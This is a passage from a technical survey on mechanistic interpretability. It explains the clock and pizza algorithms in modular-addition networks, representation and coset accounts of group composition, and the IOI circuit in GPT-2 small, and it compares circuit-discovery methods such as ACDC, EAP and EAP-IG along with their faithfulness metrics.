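This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. The addition formulas multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can compute these products because a head multiplies information from one position by a weight that can depend on another position.

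Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention weights, which could not multiply its inputs in this way. It still placed the numbers on circles, but its logits did not fit the clock formula. The algorithm they found instead starts by averaging the two vectors:

average = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on *a* + *b*. These lines cut the disc into slices, so the researchers called the algorithm the pizza. Two things are still wrong with the average. Its angle is half of what it should be, and the factor in front may be negative, which puts the point on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values correct both, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* for any angle *t*. ReLU units can compute them, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*)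 + ReLU(−*x*). The result is

pizza logit for *c* = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The two formulas differ only in the first factor. With *p* = 59 and frequency 1, the correct answer has a logit of 1 under either formula when *a* and *b* are both 10. If *a* is 40 and *b* is 10, the logit is still 1 under the clock formula but |cos(30π/59)|, or about 0.03, under the pizza formula. The points for 40 and 10 are almost opposite each other, so their average is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The problem is worse on a 12-hour dial, where the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both average to the exact centre although their sums are 8 and 10.

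Networks compensate for this by using several frequencies and adding the logits. The main pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. When the inputs differ by 30, the pizza factors at these frequencies are 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39, so two of the three still give a usable signal. A clock also benefits from several frequencies, because at frequency 1 its logit for the number next to the correct answer is 0.994, only 0.006 below the logit for the correct answer.

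The researchers then reduced the embeddings to one circle at a time. For each of the three circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in this network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. With one circle, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. In a transformer with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*, and three circles were enough for 100%. This is good evidence for two mechanisms, because the formulas predict different results for the same intervention and each network matched a different formula's predictions.

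### What decides which one a network learns

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify many networks automatically. Gradient symmetry is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input vectors. It should be near 100% for the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of those vectors. It was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct answer's logit depends heavily on *a* − *b*. It was 0.17 in the constant-attention network and 0.85 in the ordinary one.

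The researchers then trained transformers whose attention was a blend of constant and ordinary attention. Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, those with little ordinary attention learned the pizza algorithm and those with more learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. The researchers attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable while doing less for attention, whose weights remain single numbers. All the networks had the same task and correct answers, so these do not determine which algorithm a network learns.

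Some networks fell between the two, perhaps because they treat some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. Many more had no clear circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work. Their test was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have had nearly circular embeddings, but the clock and the pizza have been confirmed in only a minority of the networks in this study.

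### From numbers to groups

Modular addition is one example of composition in a group. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. One element must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, and every element must have an inverse. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S5. Composing two elements of S5 means doing one rearrangement after the other, and the result can depend on the order.

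Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to every finite group by replacing points on a circle with matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). Every representation of a finite group breaks up into irreducible ones, and each group has a fixed, finite list of these. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
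2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, use the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹) as the logit. (The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries.)

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so it is largest when *c* = *ab*, because *abc*⁻¹ is then the identity. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is twice the clock's logit. Each frequency *w* corresponds to a different representation.

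S5 has six nontrivial irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the one-dimensional "sign" representation and the four-dimensional "standard" representation together explained 85% of the variance in the logits. The sign representation is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. Removing the standard representation of *ab* from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Guessing uniformly among the 120 elements would give a loss of 4.79.

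The researchers repeated the analysis on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds for each. They concluded that all the networks used the three-step algorithm, but the choice of representations varied. Across 50 seeds on S5, the most common combination was the sign and standard representations. Some networks used the other four-dimensional representation or one of the five-dimensional ones, and none used the six-dimensional one. Transformers tended to use fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

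This study introduced the distinction between strong and weak universality. Under strong universality, similar training always leads to the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, the networks share general principles, but the particular features and circuits that implement them depend partly on chance. Chughtai and colleagues took their results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

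Some of this variation is only a difference in labelling. In modular addition with *p* = 59, suppose we relabel every number *x* as 17*x*. Addition still works, because 17*a* + 17*b* = 17(*a* + *b*), and a circle at frequency 17 under the old labels is a circle at frequency 1 under the new ones. Two networks with one frequency each therefore differ only by a relabelling of the task. Networks with several frequencies may not match under any relabelling, since relabelling multiplies all the frequencies by the same number. In S5, no relabelling that preserves composition turns one irreducible representation into another, so a network that uses a five-dimensional representation differs by more than a relabelling from one that uses only sign and standard.

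### Representations or cosets

In 2024, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on permutation groups such as S5 and described them differently than the earlier study had. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), both studies used identical conditions, but Stander and colleagues found circuits that work with cosets.

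A coset is the set we get by combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element. Of the 120 rearrangements in S5, the 24 that move the object in place 1 to place 3 form a coset. Such sets are enough to compose rearrangements without multiplying matrices. If the first rearrangement moves the object in place 1 to place 3, and the second moves the object in place 3 to place 5, then together they move the object in place 1 to place 5. A network could apply this rule to several starting places and choose the only rearrangement that fits every result.

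McCracken and colleagues say that the coset circuits refute the claim that networks generally use the representation algorithm. That may be too strong, because the two accounts share much of their mathematics. The standard representation comes from permutation matrices, in which each entry is 1 or 0 depending on whether the permutation moves an object from one particular place to another. Each entry therefore shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. If a neuron detected "place 1 to place 3", its activations, minus their average, would lie entirely within the space of the standard representation. The sign representation likewise separates even permutations from odd ones, and these two sets are also cosets. So when Chughtai and colleagues found that these two spaces explained nearly all the variance in the embeddings, the result fitted coset detectors as well as it fitted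 the representation algorithm.

The accounts disagree about the second step, in which the network combines the two inputs, and the evidence for matrix multiplication is weakest there. Of the variance in the activations of the "standard" neurons, 77% depended on one input alone, 11% lay in the directions for ρ(*ab*), and 12% was unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the unexplained part is a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU. They could remove it without harming performance, but this does not show how the ReLUs compute the product.

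### Compact proofs

The same gap existed in modular addition, where researchers knew what went into the MLP layer and what came out but had not explained what happened in between. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, filled it for pizza networks. They found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency. Its input follows a cosine shifted by some angle φ, and its effect on the logits follows a cosine shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral. Writing *s* for *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, the integral is

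∫ ReLU(cos(*s* + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with φ running from −π to π

Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, which explains how a layer of ReLUs doubles the angle without any apparent multiplication.

Yip and colleagues tested the explanation with a compact proof, a method introduced by Gross and colleagues in 2024. A compact proof guarantees something about a network's behaviour on every input, and checking it takes less work than running the network on every input. Here the integral has an exact value, so the checker only has to bound the gap between the integral and the sum of rectangles. That takes time proportional to the number of parameters, without running the layer on all 3,481 questions. The bounds Yip and colleagues obtained were not vacuous, meaning that the possible error was smaller than the quantity itself.

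Compact proofs set a demanding standard because leaving out something that matters loosens the bound or lengthens the proof, whereas the share of explained variance may stay high despite the omission. In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to group networks, aiming for a unified and verified account. But a compact proof can only partly settle the dispute between representations and cosets. A short proof based on representations would show that they capture enough of the network to guarantee its answers, but an equally short proof based on cosets might also exist.

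Yip and colleagues also explained why the logits of some pizza networks look more like a clock's. These networks have extra circles at twice each main frequency, which compensate when the pizza factor is close to zero. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such circles in their own network but thought they contributed little to its final answers. Logits alone are weak evidence for a clock, because a pizza network with these extra circles can produce similar logits.

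### One algorithm for all of them?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, the pizza and the coset circuits are versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us split a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. To add 7 and 11 modulo 15, we can work modulo 3, which gives 0, and modulo 5, which gives 3. The numbers below 15 that leave remainder 0 when divided by 3 are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5 are 3, 8 and 13. Both sets are cosets, and the only number they share is the answer, 3.

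This can't work directly for 59, which is prime. But for a neuron that follows a cosine at frequency 17, neighbouring points on the circle are 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, because 17 × 7 is one more than a multiple of 59. If the neuron peaks at 0, it is positive on the 29 numbers that are at most 14 steps of size 7 from 0 in either direction. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of this kind, and a few frequencies together identify the answer.

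A theorem shows that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus *p*. For *p* = 59, it implies that five frequencies chosen at random give at least a 90% chance that the correct logit exceeds all the others by more than 0.5. In experiments over a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically. In many networks, replacing the neurons with fitted sine waves did not reduce accuracy. When the modulus was 66, networks tended to use frequencies that divide it, for which the sets are true cosets. This result is the best evidence that the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is more than a metaphor.

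However, the definition of an approximate coset is so permissive that it admits any run of three or more neighbouring points on the circle, up to the whole circle. Any neuron that applies a ReLU to a single cosine will respond on such a run, so the account adds little to earlier descriptions, which already included the observation that neurons follow cosines. The theorem about the number of frequencies also leaves out the difference between a pizza and a clock, because it sums terms of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) without the factor that depends on *a* − *b*.

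McCracken and colleagues more or less accept this. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. At this coarser level of description, the networks share one algorithm, but that description does not predict what happens to the question 40 + 10 when an experimenter leaves only the circle at frequency 1. Predicting that result still requires distinguishing the clock from the pizza, because the correct logit should be unaffected in the clock and nearly vanish in the pizza.

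A companion study makes a bolder claim, at the finer grain. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with ordinary attention use the pizza's disc too, and that the clock does not arise in practice. They describe the input to each first-layer neuron as cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ). If φ and ψ are equal, this expands to

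(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos φ − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin φ

When the two shifts match, all neurons at a given frequency depend on two quantities, twice the coordinates of the average that the pizza algorithm computes. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons depend on four quantities, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. In one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs at the frequency the researchers examined, as in a pizza network. Across hundreds of new networks, the shifts matched nearly as closely with ordinary attention as with constant attention.

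These results make it doubtful that ordinary-attention networks are pure clocks, but they do not show that the two kinds of network are the same. The formula for a neuron's input adds a term in *a* to a term in *b*. This rules out the clock's multiplication by assumption, so the case against the clock depends on how well the formula fits. In an appendix, the researchers report that some neurons in ordinary-attention networks also contain a term in *a* + *b*, which is what a clock computes. They also measured gradient symmetry on every possible triple of inputs and output, and describe the difference between the two architectures as "very strong". Ordinary-attention networks varied widely on this measure. The clock and the pizza therefore look more like the ends of a range than two separate kinds, which fits the mixtures that Zhong and colleagues suspected.

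Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, whereas those trained on modular addition use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traced this difference to the choice of coordinates. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the base can be 3. Then 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network no longer appears to use all frequencies, and its algorithm is a clock. This reordering loses no information, whereas the approximate Chinese remainder account makes the clock and the pizza alike by omitting a term.

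### Which representations training selects

If all networks trained on a task share a family of algorithms, they may still differ in which members they use and how often. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) answered part of this question in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that when a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs is trained on a group's complete composition table, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate from almost every random starting point. The proof uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate while the network's outputs are small.

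For groups in which order does not matter, such as modular addition, they also proved that each non-trivial representation is equally likely. A very wide network would therefore contain all of them regardless of its seed, and the variation that was evidence against strong universality would disappear. This agrees with earlier findings that one-layer networks without learned embeddings use every frequency. Networks with learned embeddings typically use between three and seven frequencies, so which ones they use can still vary.

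Up to a constant and an overall scale, the logits of these very wide networks are 2 for the correct answer and 1 each for *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*. For 3 + 5, the answer 8 scores 2, while 6 and 10 each score 1. This pattern fits neither of the earlier formulas. A clock running at every frequency would produce only the peak at 8.

In groups where the order of combining elements matters, networks are not equally likely to learn every representation. On S4, the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects, He and colleagues found that neurons learned higher-dimensional representations more often. A representation of dimension *d* has *d*² coefficients, so larger representations start with a larger share of the random initial weights, and training amplifies that difference.

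This seems to contradict the earlier result for S5, where the one-dimensional sign representation was among the most common and the six-dimensional one never appeared, partly because the two studies counted different things. Chughtai and colleagues counted the networks in which a representation affected the logits, while He and colleagues counted neurons. In the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, 119 neurons served the standard representation and only 7 served sign, so the larger representation was far ahead by neuron count there too. The difference in counting doesn't explain why the six-dimensional representation was missing, but the S5 networks used ReLUs and a penalty on large weights, and either might have suppressed it.

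*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) predicts the opposite bias. It finds that networks composing a sequence of elements learn lower-dimensional representations before higher-dimensional ones, which the paper calls a form of strong universality. The effect becomes pronounced as the sequence gets longer but is slight with two inputs, which would explain why Chughtai and colleagues saw only a loose trend. Their networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but did not learn the others in strict order of dimension. A fixed order of learning would also be a weaker kind of universality than reaching the same final circuit, since two networks could follow the same order and stop at different points.

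Levine's survey *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026) lists the general question as an open problem. The problem is to find, for a given group and a network of fixed width, the probability that training selects each set of representations, as a function of the width and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Levine suggests the frequencies from the 2023 study as the data that a theorem giving these probabilities would have to explain.

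## Locating circuits in language models by intervention

Researchers could test explanations of the modular addition networks against exact formulas for the logits. No such formula exists for a language model that completes an English sentence, so researchers look for its circuits by changing activations and measuring how the output changes. The best-known result is still the circuit for the IOI task that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022.

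### The IOI circuit

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, which make up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven classes. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", they do the following:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "and", record that the word before it was "John" |
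| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it stood |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word that followed the first, which gives the same information |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
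| Negative name mover | 2 | At the final "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if an experimenter removes the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching lets a change spread to everything downstream, so it doesn't show whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads. Path patching isolates the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver:

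1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save all activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence again. Give the sender its output from the three-name sentence, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLP layers recompute. Save the value that the receiver now has.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more with only the receiver changed to this saved value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit gap between the two names.

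The first receiver was the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first) sharply reduced the gap, which identified them as the name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, so these are the negative name movers.

The next step was to find what determines where the name movers attend. An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier one, then collects information, called values, mainly from the positions whose keys match best. When the receiver was the name movers' queries, four S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. Their values depended on duplicate token and induction heads, and the keys of the induction heads depended on the previous token heads.

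Path patching shows that a connection matters but not what information it carries, so each class of heads needed further tests. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-ranked tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads could pass on which name repeats, where it first stood, or both. Wang and colleagues tested these possibilities by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Position mattered more than the name itself. When the altered sentences had random names in the same positions, the logit gap fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the repeated name but reversed its position, the gap became −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Reversing both name and position gave −3.16.

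This position signal, which indicates whether the repeated name comes first or second, is the feature in our earlier example. Reversing it in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of reversing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect. So there is good evidence that the network represents and uses this feature, and that the duplicate token and induction heads supply it. The account still doesn't explain how the induction heads compute it.

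The circuit was also used to predict errors. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model ranked the subject above the correct name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the share was 0.4%.

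However, the 26 heads are only part of the mechanism. All the circuit experiments left the MLP layers in place, and the model could not do the task without those after the first.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness by the difference between the full model's average logit gap and the average gap after ablating all heads outside the circuit. The full model's gap was 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the gap.

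Many later studies also subtract what the model does with everything ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the chosen measure of performance and ∅ is the empty circuit. Suppose the full model has a gap of 4, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit 2. Its faithfulness is then 3/5, or 60%, although 2 is only half of 4. A circuit can score above 100% if it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does.

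A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads or the three heads with the least clear attention patterns. It had 13 heads, and its logit gap was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. They therefore proposed two criteria besides faithfulness.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model behave similarly after the same components are removed from both. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small. A circuit that includes only one of two redundant pathways fails this test, because removing that pathway leaves the circuit unable to do the task, while the model still answers correctly using the other.

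Minimality requires that, for each component *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of other components such that removing both *v* and *K* gives substantially different performance from removing *K* alone. *K* must be allowed to vary because a redundant component may affect performance only when the component that duplicates it is removed.

Every head in the IOI circuit passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit gap. The evidence for completeness was weaker. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model produced only small differences between the two, but a search for the worst sets found one with a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit gap, so the circuit omits something the model can use.

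Saying that a circuit realises a feature involves five claims. Faithfulness mainly supports the claim that these components compute the feature, because it shows that they are enough to produce the answer. Minimality supports the same claim by checking that each component contributes. Completeness bears on whether other components do the same job. To show that the intact network uses a component, an experimenter has to disrupt it while the rest of the network runs normally. None of the three criteria shows whether another model would have the same circuit or what a head represents. The experiments on position were necessary to address what the heads represent.

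### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, too many to examine by hand for each new task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which removes these connections one at a time. It needs clean prompts, which produce the behaviour, and matching corrupted prompts, which do not.

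1. Start with the whole network and visit its components in order from output to input.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted permanently. Otherwise restore it.
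4. Continue with the next edge.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit that researchers had already found by hand. It was less successful on the IOI task. When the researchers measured the logit gap, it missed the negative name movers, because a method that looks for good performance has no reason to keep heads that make performance worse. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

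Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*,

EAP score = (*z*′u − *z*u) · ∇v*L*

Here *z*u and *z*′u are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts. *L* is a loss, such as the logit gap with its sign reversed, and ∇v*L* is its gradient with respect to the input of *v* on the clean prompt. The score estimates how much corrupting the edge would raise the loss.

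Edge attribution patching (EAP) works well only if the gradient is roughly constant between the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose an edge carries a number *z* that adds min(*z*, 1) to the logit gap, and *z* is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge would lower the gap by 1. But at *z* = 3 a small change has no effect, so the gradient and the edge's EAP score are both zero.

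Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the gradient over blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. If *x* and *x*′ are the clean and corrupted input embeddings,

EAP-IG score = (*z*′u − *z*u) · (1/*m*) Σ ∇v*L*(*x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′)), summed over *k* = 1 to *m*

If *z* changes in proportion to the input, five steps put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gap is sensitive to *z* only at 0.6, so the average gradient has size 0.2 and the estimated loss increase is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The true increase is 1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer.

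Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The difference was greatest in subject-verb agreement, where EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP gave a low score to the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. But on the IOI task, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the methods used the logit gap, while circuits based on exact patching soon passed 0.8.

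Surprisingly, EAP-IG did not consistently estimate the effects of edges more accurately than EAP. But Hanna and colleagues found that it was better at identifying the few dozen most important edges, which a small circuit depends on.

A third approach learns which edges to keep. Each edge *e* has a mask value *i*e between 0 and 1, and component *v* receives

input to *v* = Σ (*i*e*z*u + (1 − *i*e)*z*′u), summed over its incoming edges

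A mask of 1 passes the clean activation, and a mask of 0 passes the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while penalising the number of edges kept, and the researcher then rounds the masks to 0 or 1. Unlike EAP, this method accounts for how edges work together. However, when Conmy and colleagues applied one such method, subnetwork probing, to networks with reset weights, it could still improve its score somewhat, which suggests that its flexibility sometimes lets it find circuits that are not there.

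### AND gates and OR gates

Researchers call it noising when they copy corrupted activations into a clean run, and denoising when they copy clean activations into a corrupted one. In the earlier example from Heimersheim and Nanda, where C depends on A and B, the two find different components. If only C connects to the output and the experimenter patches one component at a time, these are the components that have an effect:

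| Circuit | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | A, B and C | C only |
| C = A OR B | C only | A, B and C |

A sweep in one direction can therefore miss two of the three components even if every measurement is perfectly accurate.

Removing edges one after another, as ACDC does, only partly solves the problem. If ACDC reaches the edge from A in the OR circuit first, corrupting that edge changes nothing, so ACDC removes it permanently. The edge from B is then essential and stays. In the opposite order, ACDC would keep the edge from A and remove the one from B. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the corresponding case for AND gates, where a greedy search that uses denoising may recover only one of the two inputs.

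Denoising can also overstate the importance of components near the end of a circuit. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the prediction, because its clean value already incorporates the head's output. Noising would show that the head and both words are also necessary.

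*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that changing a model's behaviour by patching a set of components does not justify calling that set "the mechanism". The result shows that the set can control the output, but other sets might work equally well. Testing in both directions helps, but it would not reveal every combination of redundant parts.

### How the ablation changes the score

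In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in the size of the parts they ablated, whether they ablated components or connections, which values they substituted and at which positions, the direction of the patch, and whether they patched the circuit or everything else.

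These choices greatly affect the IOI circuit's score. The original 87% came from replacing each head's output with its average and treating each position in the sentence separately. Using the head's output on another sentence instead gave lower scores, as did ablating heads at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, still at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below zero. Ablating connections at specific positions most closely matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, so the high score from that method is a problem for the original result.

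The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit gaps before or after dividing the circuit's gap by the full model's. Suppose the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method gave much higher scores for the IOI circuit, and that a few individual sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Scores also varied widely among ordinary sentences, so a good average partly reflects errors that cancel out.

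Some of these disagreements arise because the methods test different things. In the Tracr network that computes the fraction of tokens that are the letter x, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero (zero ablation) destroys this information, but replacing its value with the one from another input does not. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. ACDC and two other methods had seemed to fail on this network because the researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to run the methods and to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

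A similar choice arises with the IOI task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation suits one who takes that for granted. Not every difference between studies has such an explanation. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections the search rejected, so they score a much larger circuit than the one in their diagram. On a copying task in Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

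### Formal tests of a circuit

A faithfulness score does not specify how much error is acceptable. A formal hypothesis test starts from a claim, such as that the circuit performs a task as well as the full model, and checks whether the measured results are compatible with it. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. The paper also cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some types of harmless input.

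How much a failure matters depends on the claim under test. If the claim is that the circuit matches the model's behaviour exactly, any approximate circuit, even one that reproduces 99% of that behaviour, will fail once the experimenter has tried enough sentences. Systematic failure on a recognisable kind of input is more serious, because it suggests that the model does something on those inputs that the circuit omits.

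Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stricter procedure that can test separate paths from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so researchers often cannot apply the procedure in full.

### How the methods compare

MIB, the benchmark that Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on the same prompts and the same ablations. It covers four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The four language models range from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. To avoid choosing one circuit size, MIB measures faithfulness *f*(*k*) while keeping different fractions *k* of the edges, and summarises the curve in two ways:

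CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, with *k* running from 0 to 1 in both

A high CPR means that the circuits perform the task well, and a low CMD means that they behave like the model. If faithfulness were 2 at every size, CPR would be 2, which looks excellent, but CMD would be 1, which is worse than random circuits score in MIB. CMD is the better measure for understanding how the model itself works.

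Mueller and colleagues reported these CMD scores, among others:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| EAP with average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
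| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG had the best average over all tasks and models. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, perhaps because it needs so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Replacing activations with their average values did poorly too, but this result is less informative because MIB evaluates every circuit by swapping in activations from another prompt, which favours methods that search in the same way.

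Later in 2025, three teams entered a competition based on MIB's circuit track. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best CPR scores generally came from averaging several methods. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised CPR from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43 but left CMD at 0.03, so the gain came from circuits that exceeded the model's own performance. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the training prompts. This gave strong CMD scores on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 its CMD was worse than EAP-IG's, at 0.45 against 0.14.

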